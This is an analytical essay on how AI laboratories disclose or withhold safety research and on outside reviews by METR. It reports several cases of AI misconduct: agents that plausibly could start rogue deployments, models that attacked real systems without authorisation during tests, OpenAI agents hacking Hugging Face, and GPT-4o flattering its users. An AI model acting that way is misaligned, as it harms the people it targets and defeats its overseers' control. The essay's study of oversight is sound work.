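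Later counts are either broader or not divided by company. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covered all research on generative AI from 2020 to March 2025 and credited Google with 969 papers, OpenAI with 64 and Anthropic with 62. The Google figure combines Google DeepMind with the rest of a far larger company. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic and OpenAI had the most citations, ahead of Google DeepMind and well ahead of leading universities, so paper counts are a poor guide to how much other researchers use the work. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted safety papers accepted at research conferences, whoever wrote them, and found that the number grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. A laboratory that doubled its output over those years would still have had a much smaller share of the field at the end.

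All such counts omit work that companies publish in other forms, such as Anthropic's system card of more than two hundred pages and OpenAI's blog post on how an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. Some of the most informative recent disclosures have also been blog posts.

### What rivals have shared

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and on 27 August both published the results on their blogs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). They wanted to find problems their own tests might have missed. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

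The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning model o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes. The finding about o3 is easier to believe than most results in a system card, because Anthropic gained nothing commercially by reporting that a competitor's model was better aligned.

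The exchange covered only models that were already on sale, and the companies chose the tests themselves. It survived a commercial dispute earlier that August, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI's staff had broken terms that forbid using it to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations.

OpenAI's next notable disclosure helped its competitors more directly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026, reported OpenAI's internal measurements of how well its models predict text before any further training. A language model gives a probability, p, to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the loss, so lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that gave every correct token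 a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time.

The scores covered 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) used them to calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the first rate raises the typical probability a model assigns to the correct token by about 2% a year, and the second by about 17%. Outsiders could not see this acceleration until OpenAI published the scores.

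Outsiders still cannot check OpenAI's result, because it measured the loss on text from its own codebase, which nobody else has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The scores also leave out the later stages of training, which account for much of what recent models can do. By this measure, GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier.

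Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. He wants laboratories to agree on limits to progress, which requires a common measure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, thanked him and said that Anthropic had shared less. On 30 November, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to do the same. Four days later, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describing it as a response in kind and adding that laboratories rarely share such data.

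The sequence resembles the economic model in which each disclosure makes staying silent look worse, except that the audience here was other researchers instead of customers. But Anthropic may have released the curve without any pressure, since in September it had already published internal measurements of how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

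Kaplan's figures, like Pachocki's, supported his own argument, which was that loss alone would be a poor basis for limits. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. These figures may be accurate, but a company that discloses voluntarily can choose to release data when it helps its case.

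In the same post, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. Training computation was one of the subjects on which companies had disclosed least in the 2025 transparency index, and public estimates had typically been too high. The California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models use the same number as their threshold. If the legal method of counting gives a similar result, most of the year's Claude models fall below the level at which those laws require a report, though Anthropic publishes system cards for them anyway. The information could have helped the legislators who chose the threshold, but Anthropic released it after all three states had passed their laws.

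### Late and missing system cards

Outsiders can more easily catch a company withholding something when they know what to expect and when. A model's release date and the date of its system card are both public.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, on 25 March 2025 and published a model card on 16 April. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that the documentation would come when the model was generally available. That is a weak excuse, since the public was already using the model. Google had promised at the White House in 2023 to publish a report on every significant new model. OpenAI released its deep research agent to paying customers on 2 February 2025 and published the system card on 25 February. It published no system card for GPT-4.1 that April, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. This explanation is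 more defensible, because the White House pledge applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, but it lets OpenAI decide which of its own models count as frontier models.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without any safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and xAI published a short model card in August, about six weeks after the release.

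Customers deciding whether to use Grok 4 in July had no test results to consult, and the company lost nothing by publishing late. A late model card does not show that a company skipped its tests. Hendrycks may well have been right, and staff may take longer to write up results than to obtain them.

### Disputes about what to publish

Outsiders seldom learn that a laboratory has withheld a paper unless an employee tells them, because research papers have no expected publication date. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former staff, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers. Work on generative AI that the company considered strategic could face a six-month embargo. One researcher said the company had stopped a paper showing that Gemini compared badly with GPT-4. Managers had also blocked a paper about a vulnerability in ChatGPT, reportedly because they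 worried it would look like an attack on a competitor. A person close to the company denied that it blocked research on security flaws and said it gives other companies time to fix them before it publishes. Google DeepMind said it publishes hundreds of papers a year and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

Both accounts could be accurate. A company can publish hundreds of papers and still withhold the few that would embarrass it, and the number it publishes would hardly change.

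OpenAI faced a similar complaint about its research on AI's economic effects. Wired reported in December 2025 that at least two members of the economic research team had left, and that people familiar with the matter thought the company had become reluctant to publish findings about harms such as job losses. One of those who left, the economist Tom Cunningham, had written to colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them. OpenAI said the team's work was rigorous and helped the public understand how AI was affecting the economy.

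David Robinson's criticism draws on his firsthand experience leading the writing of OpenAI's public safety reports. He resigned after three and a half years, having worked on the reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

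Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) quotes Robinson objecting to OpenAI's method of releasing systems, finding problems and then improving the safeguards. He thinks this method guarantees periodic failures that grow as the systems become more capable. He does not accuse OpenAI of publishing false reports in the quoted passages. But if he is right, even an honest and complete launch report has a serious limitation, because the company writes it before most of the failures have happened.

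People who leave are an unrepresentative sample. Dissatisfied employees have more reason to speak than contented ones, and an employee whose paper the company rejected may not accept that it was a bad paper. Confidentiality rules bias the sample the other way. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. No report connects the dismissals with Robinson's departure, and they may have been justified, but they probably made other employees more careful about what they tell outsiders.

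### The cryptography findings

In all of these disputes, critics could say the company should have published, but that is much harder to argue for the discoveries Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026.

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in a practical amount of time. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not disclose which algorithms were affected, what methods they had used or exactly when they made the discoveries. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses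 did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

The case for secrecy is strong. A company can fix a programming error with an update, but a flaw in the mathematics forces everyone to replace the algorithm, which takes years in a bank or a hospital. Publishing the attack method today would give it to attackers while most systems were still exposed. Even if attackers learned only the algorithm's name, they would know where to look. Defenders do not need the method, because the advice to move to the post-quantum standards is the same whatever the flaw is.

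Anthropic had acted differently five months earlier, in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world is choosing new algorithms and public attacks show which ones to trust.

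Outsiders could also check some of those results. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and check whether it recovers the secret keys. A claim to have made an attack somewhat faster, as with AES, takes expert judgement to assess, even when a computer has checked the proof. Outsiders can't run anything to test the December findings. Anthropic published attacks on unused schemes and withheld ones that affect live systems, which suggests that danger was its real reason for withholding them. A company protecting its research lead would have had reason to withhold both.

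Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued in Fortune the day before the joint statement that researchers should disclose with care but should not slow down, because no one can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies cited her to defend continuing to test their models. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) asked the companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, but the companies announced no pause.

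Her argument allows for keeping the methods secret for now, but it weakens the case for long secrecy. Suppose that each month there is a 5% chance that a hostile group finds the flaw for itself. The chance that the secret is still safe is then 0.95⁶, or about 74%, after six months and 0.95²⁴, or about 29%, after two years. The 5% is invented, but two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that the real figure is not negligible. Secrecy is therefore useful only if people use the time to replace the algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems off them in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. They have not said when, or whether, they will publish the methods.

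In the meantime the public has to trust the two companies, and there are some reasons to do so. The government has confirmed the discoveries, both competitors have signed the same account, and both are taking on an expensive migration that they would not otherwise have hurried. But the official warnings were hard to reconcile. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal bodies issued a notice on 2 December that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA, in its own notice that day, warned of "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings rattled markets before the companies and the government coordinated their statements.

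Perhaps the NSA was thinking of information that must stay secret for decades, which an enemy could record now and decrypt later, but readers could not tell. Bitcoin owners, whose signatures rely on elliptic-curve mathematics, also could not learn whether the models had broken it. Officials could reduce this uncertainty without revealing a method by stating what kind of information is at risk and for how long.

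### Hazard, competition and reputation

Companies withhold research for at least three reasons, though they tend to describe every omission as a matter of responsibility. Outsiders should not treat these reasons alike.

| Reason | What the company fears | When the reason should lapse | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Someone will use the result to cause harm | When defences are in place or the method is widely known | The December 2026 cryptography methods |
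| Competition | Rivals will copy the work | When rivals have caught up | Much of what OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report |
| Reputation | Readers will think less of the company | It may never lapse | The alleged blocking of an unflattering Gemini paper |

Of the three reasons for withholding research, only hazard can justify secrecy by the public's interest alone. A company that withholds hazardous research should be willing to tell those who can defend against the danger, as Anthropic and OpenAI told the government, and should expect to publish eventually. Competition can also justify some secrecy, since a company that could keep nothing to itself might do less research, but it is a poor reason to withhold a safety technique that would protect a rival's customers. Companies never give reputation as a reason, and it comes to light through leaks, so it is probably more common than is publicly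 known.

Safety and commercial reasons for withholding also overlap. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could accelerate other developers. Withholding that evidence could both slow a race towards dangerous AI and protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, so readers cannot tell from the stated reason which of these motivated the redaction.

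### What outsiders can infer

People outside a laboratory don't know how much safety research it has finished, so they can't calculate what share it publishes. A fall in the number of papers could mean less research, more secrecy or a move from papers to blog posts.

Selective publication can mislead readers even when every published result is true. Suppose a laboratory publishes ten safety findings in a year, eight favourable to its models and two unfavourable. Readers cannot tell from these ten papers whether the laboratory withheld others. If it published everything, 80% of its findings were favourable. If it published all the favourable findings but only a third of the unfavourable ones, then 8 of its 14 findings, or 57%, were favourable.

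Anthropic and OpenAI have both published findings unfavourable to themselves. Anthropic reported that o3 was better aligned than its own models, and OpenAI admitted that it had released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, despite its testers' doubts. OpenAI made its admission after millions of users had seen the problem, so it is weaker evidence of candour than an unfavourable finding that no outsider could have discovered. If the leaks about Google DeepMind and OpenAI's economists are accurate, laboratories do suppress some research, but the leaks don't show how much.

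A laboratory could disclose how many safety studies it withholds without publishing anything dangerous. It could publicly list each study when it begins, as medical researchers register clinical trials, and later say which ones it withheld and whether the reason was hazard or competition. Anthropic already gives notice of each redaction in its risk reports. None of the major charters and pledges requires a laboratory to give similar notice when it withholds an entire study.

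## Outside reviews of unpublished safety evidence

A laboratory that won't publish evidence can still show it to an outside reviewer, who then publishes a judgement but not the evidence. Shareholders similarly rely on an accountant to audit a company's books, since few of them will ever see the invoices. O'Neill's argument allows for trust through intermediaries, provided that people have some way to check those intermediaries. The best-documented intermediary in AI safety is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

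### The terms of a review

A reviewer who sees only a company's written account can find gaps in its argument but may never learn what the company left out. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read a version with five passages that the public version omits. Other reviewers have had much closer access. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and another later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive the "employee-like access" that the company had promised outside evaluators.

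Anthropic wants its evaluators to be operationally and financially independent. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI laboratories. Gyges thinks METR would probably fail the standard of independence applied to accountants. Gyges also objects to a comparison that Anthropic's chief executive drew between METR and the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisor. This is a good reason not to treat METR as a regulator, but its findings can still be informative.

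A company with the right to cut passages from a review could remove criticism, so METR tells readers whether a company removed anything that mattered to the review's conclusions. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR also listed the removed material, which included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it had affected the conclusions.

METR also reported in May 2026 that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). It released its original review together with an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes, so readers could see what had changed after the criticism.

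### The Frontier Risk Report

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and described how its staff used and monitored AI and how fast the technology was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve.

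In the assessment, METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small one, but not one that would survive a determined effort to shut it down. It expected that within months such deployments would be harder to shut down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that broad access allowed it to reach a conclusion without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. Outsiders could not have reached the same conclusion from the system cards of released models.

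According to the redaction statement, no company removed anything important to METR's conclusions, apart from cuts noted in the text. This assurance is more informative than a company's own notice of a redaction, because METR had seen the missing material and had no product to protect. But METR decided what counted as important, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

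METR disclosed other compromises. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, though it made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. To preserve its working relationships, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. As a result, customers could not use the report to choose the safest developer, and developers had little to gain commercially by doing better than the others.

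The most serious compromise was that a company could leave silently at any time before it approved the disclosure of its information. If a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked METR's findings, the public report might have looked the same. Nothing suggests this happened, but readers can't rule it out.

### Agreement for different reasons

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the main steps of the argument: models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, Anthropic is unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and safeguards would probably limit much of the harm from any remaining misalignment.

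In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument using the internal version of the report. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

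The reasons matter because a model's capabilities can change quickly. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a model that is able to cause it, a model that would try, and safeguards that fail. With these invented figures, a company and a reviewer agree about today's model and disagree sharply about the next one:

| | Able to cause it | Would try if able | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
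| Company, today's model | 50% | 2% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Reviewer, today's model | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Company, next model | 100% | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Reviewer, next model | 100% | 20% | 50% | 10% |

Someone who read only the two verdicts on today's model would think that the reviewer had confirmed the company's case.

The internal version also included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, which led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version could therefore have agreed with the rating and still had too much confidence in the monitoring. A redaction notice would not have corrected this, because readers could not tell from it whether the missing material was reassuring. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since details of weak monitoring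 could be dangerous to publish, but only someone who had seen them could warn readers that they made the monitoring look weaker.

The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so they could have missed anything Anthropic left out of both versions. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

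The two versions of the report also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the increase as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2", while Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's estimate, but readers could not tell how close it was to the doubling that Anthropic's policy treats as a threshold.

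### A verdict without most of its evidence

METR investigated this acceleration between August and October 2026. Brinsa reports that Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with its researchers, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

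METR's main analysis of the benchmark scores gave 1.9, but other assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Because the scores alone were inconclusive, METR also relied on other evidence, including much that Anthropic redacted for fear of helping other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check.

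The terms of METR's reviews in 2026 varied considerably:

| Subject | What the reviewers saw | Company's control | Stated effect of redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue deployments at four companies | Internal models and answers to questions | Could redact its own information or leave | Nothing important cut, except where noted |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact | No redactions |
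| Acceleration of Anthropic's research | Unreleased scores, training metrics and interviews | Could redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence cut |

Anthropic could have vetoed the earlier review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, but cut nothing from it. Those reviewers had only Anthropic's report to discuss. Anthropic cut a great deal from the later review, for which METR had much better access, including data that no outsider had seen before. A long list of redactions may therefore mean that a company let the reviewers see more.

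### Incidents described by more than one party

In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models, deliberately giving them internet access and turning off their cyber safeguards. In ten runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute was not yet sure when an agent had understood that its actions were real.

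The institute had designed the test and Anthropic had trained the model, so each had a reason to blame the other. In its first statement, Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate such models safely. Both published fuller accounts in October. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the institute wrote that no harm had resulted. It had also replayed the scenario and found that Mythos 5 attacked at no lower a rate when told its target was a real, unrelated person. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Readers could compare the developer's judgement with an outside body's experiments, and Anthropic's harsh description of its own product made it harder to dismiss the incident as a badly designed test.

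Nobody published a comparable account of three other incidents, in which Claude models got into real systems during tests that an outside firm built for Anthropic. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude had apparently believed its targets were simulated. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

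Preparing for an outside review led Anthropic to find a fourth incident in August. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that its original search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. It has agreed to an investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, in which employees may share confidential information. It also published the full transcript of the incident that worried it most so that others could analyse it.

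### Publishing the evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR says reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra accepts that other scientists will have to trust METR not to lie, but thinks they should not have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions if they could read the evidence and form their own view.

Cotra's argument starts from how little anyone knows about the risk of losing control of AI. Accountants can verify a balance sheet because accounting has settled rules, but there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Cotra finds companies' claims on the subject too imprecise to verify or disprove. She therefore thinks outside investigators should spend less effort checking those claims and more producing evidence. In its own proposal, METR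 asks developers to help it study their internal incidents, whether their agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up their research.

Publication would also let companies learn from one another, since sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. Cotra says laboratory researchers already read rivals' system cards and risk reports to learn what works, but find too little detail to copy it. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from faster development than company employees do, could join the debate about safety standards. They could also tell rigorous reviewers from lenient ones. This is the best answer to Gyges's doubts about METR's independence, because reviewers' friendships with laboratory staff matter less when strangers can check the reasoning.

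Cotra had tried this approach that summer, when she, Ryan Greenblatt and Hjalmar Wijk investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises with about 1,300 transcripts and took no payment. OpenAI could redact their 90-plus-page account, but they said OpenAI cut nothing important to their conclusions. Cotra believes a careful reader's interpretation would be about as good as hers. The team did not publish its code or prompts, so readers could assess its reasoning but could not repeat the whole analysis.

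### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, has proposed going much further. In its *Plan A*, published in July 2026, the United States and China would jointly regulate advanced AI under a rule of "total research transparency". Roughly, anyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and run any experiment a researcher can run. Model weights would stay secret even from researchers, and the plan would also protect customers' data and a small amount of other sensitive information.

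Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, supports total research transparency in principle, partly because of her experience with the Frontier Risk Report. METR had to show in advance that each question had an obvious connection to misalignment. It could ask whether models reasoned in "neuralese", an internal code, instead of English, and all four companies said they did not use designs that allowed this. But METR could not ask the companies to describe their training in detail, so it was unlikely to discover problems it had not already thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months only a few people at METR could discuss the material, and new considerations quickly came up once they could talk to others.

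Under total transparency, outsiders would not need to know in advance what to ask. Researchers at rival companies, who have the expertise and a motive to find fault, could point out a violation as it happened. A company would also find it much harder to train a hidden loyalty to itself into a system that governments depend on. But Cotra calls the proposal "a very tall order", because companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, and warns that anything less than total transparency would make it harder to know whether to trust powerful AI systems.

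### Trade secrets, security and capacity

Trade secrets are a stronger objection to voluntary publication than to *Plan A*. A company that publishes its methods when others don't helps competitors who give nothing in return, and it may speed up a race it considers dangerous. If an agreement bound every developer and limited how fast they could proceed, each would lose its secrets but gain everyone else's, and copying would speed up the race less. Without such an agreement, a company could promise to release redacted evidence after a fixed period, when rivals would probably have caught up anyway.

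Even confidential reviews carry a security risk, because every reviewer who holds a company's secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense, and in May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to its unreleased models by codename. These precautions protect the secrets but limit the wider discussion that Cotra found so useful.

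Reviewers also have limited time. Three people spending six days on 1,300 transcripts would each have to read about 72 a day. Anthropic's search covered hundreds of millions of transcripts, and it used Claude to review the 9.2 million its first scan flagged. An outside investigator would therefore have to decide how far to rely on a company's model to search for that company's failures. Demand for reviews is likely to grow, because companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent evaluators.

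METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Outside reviewers can use money to hire more staff, but they probably can't quickly find many people who understand how advanced models are trained and have no close ties to the companies that train them.
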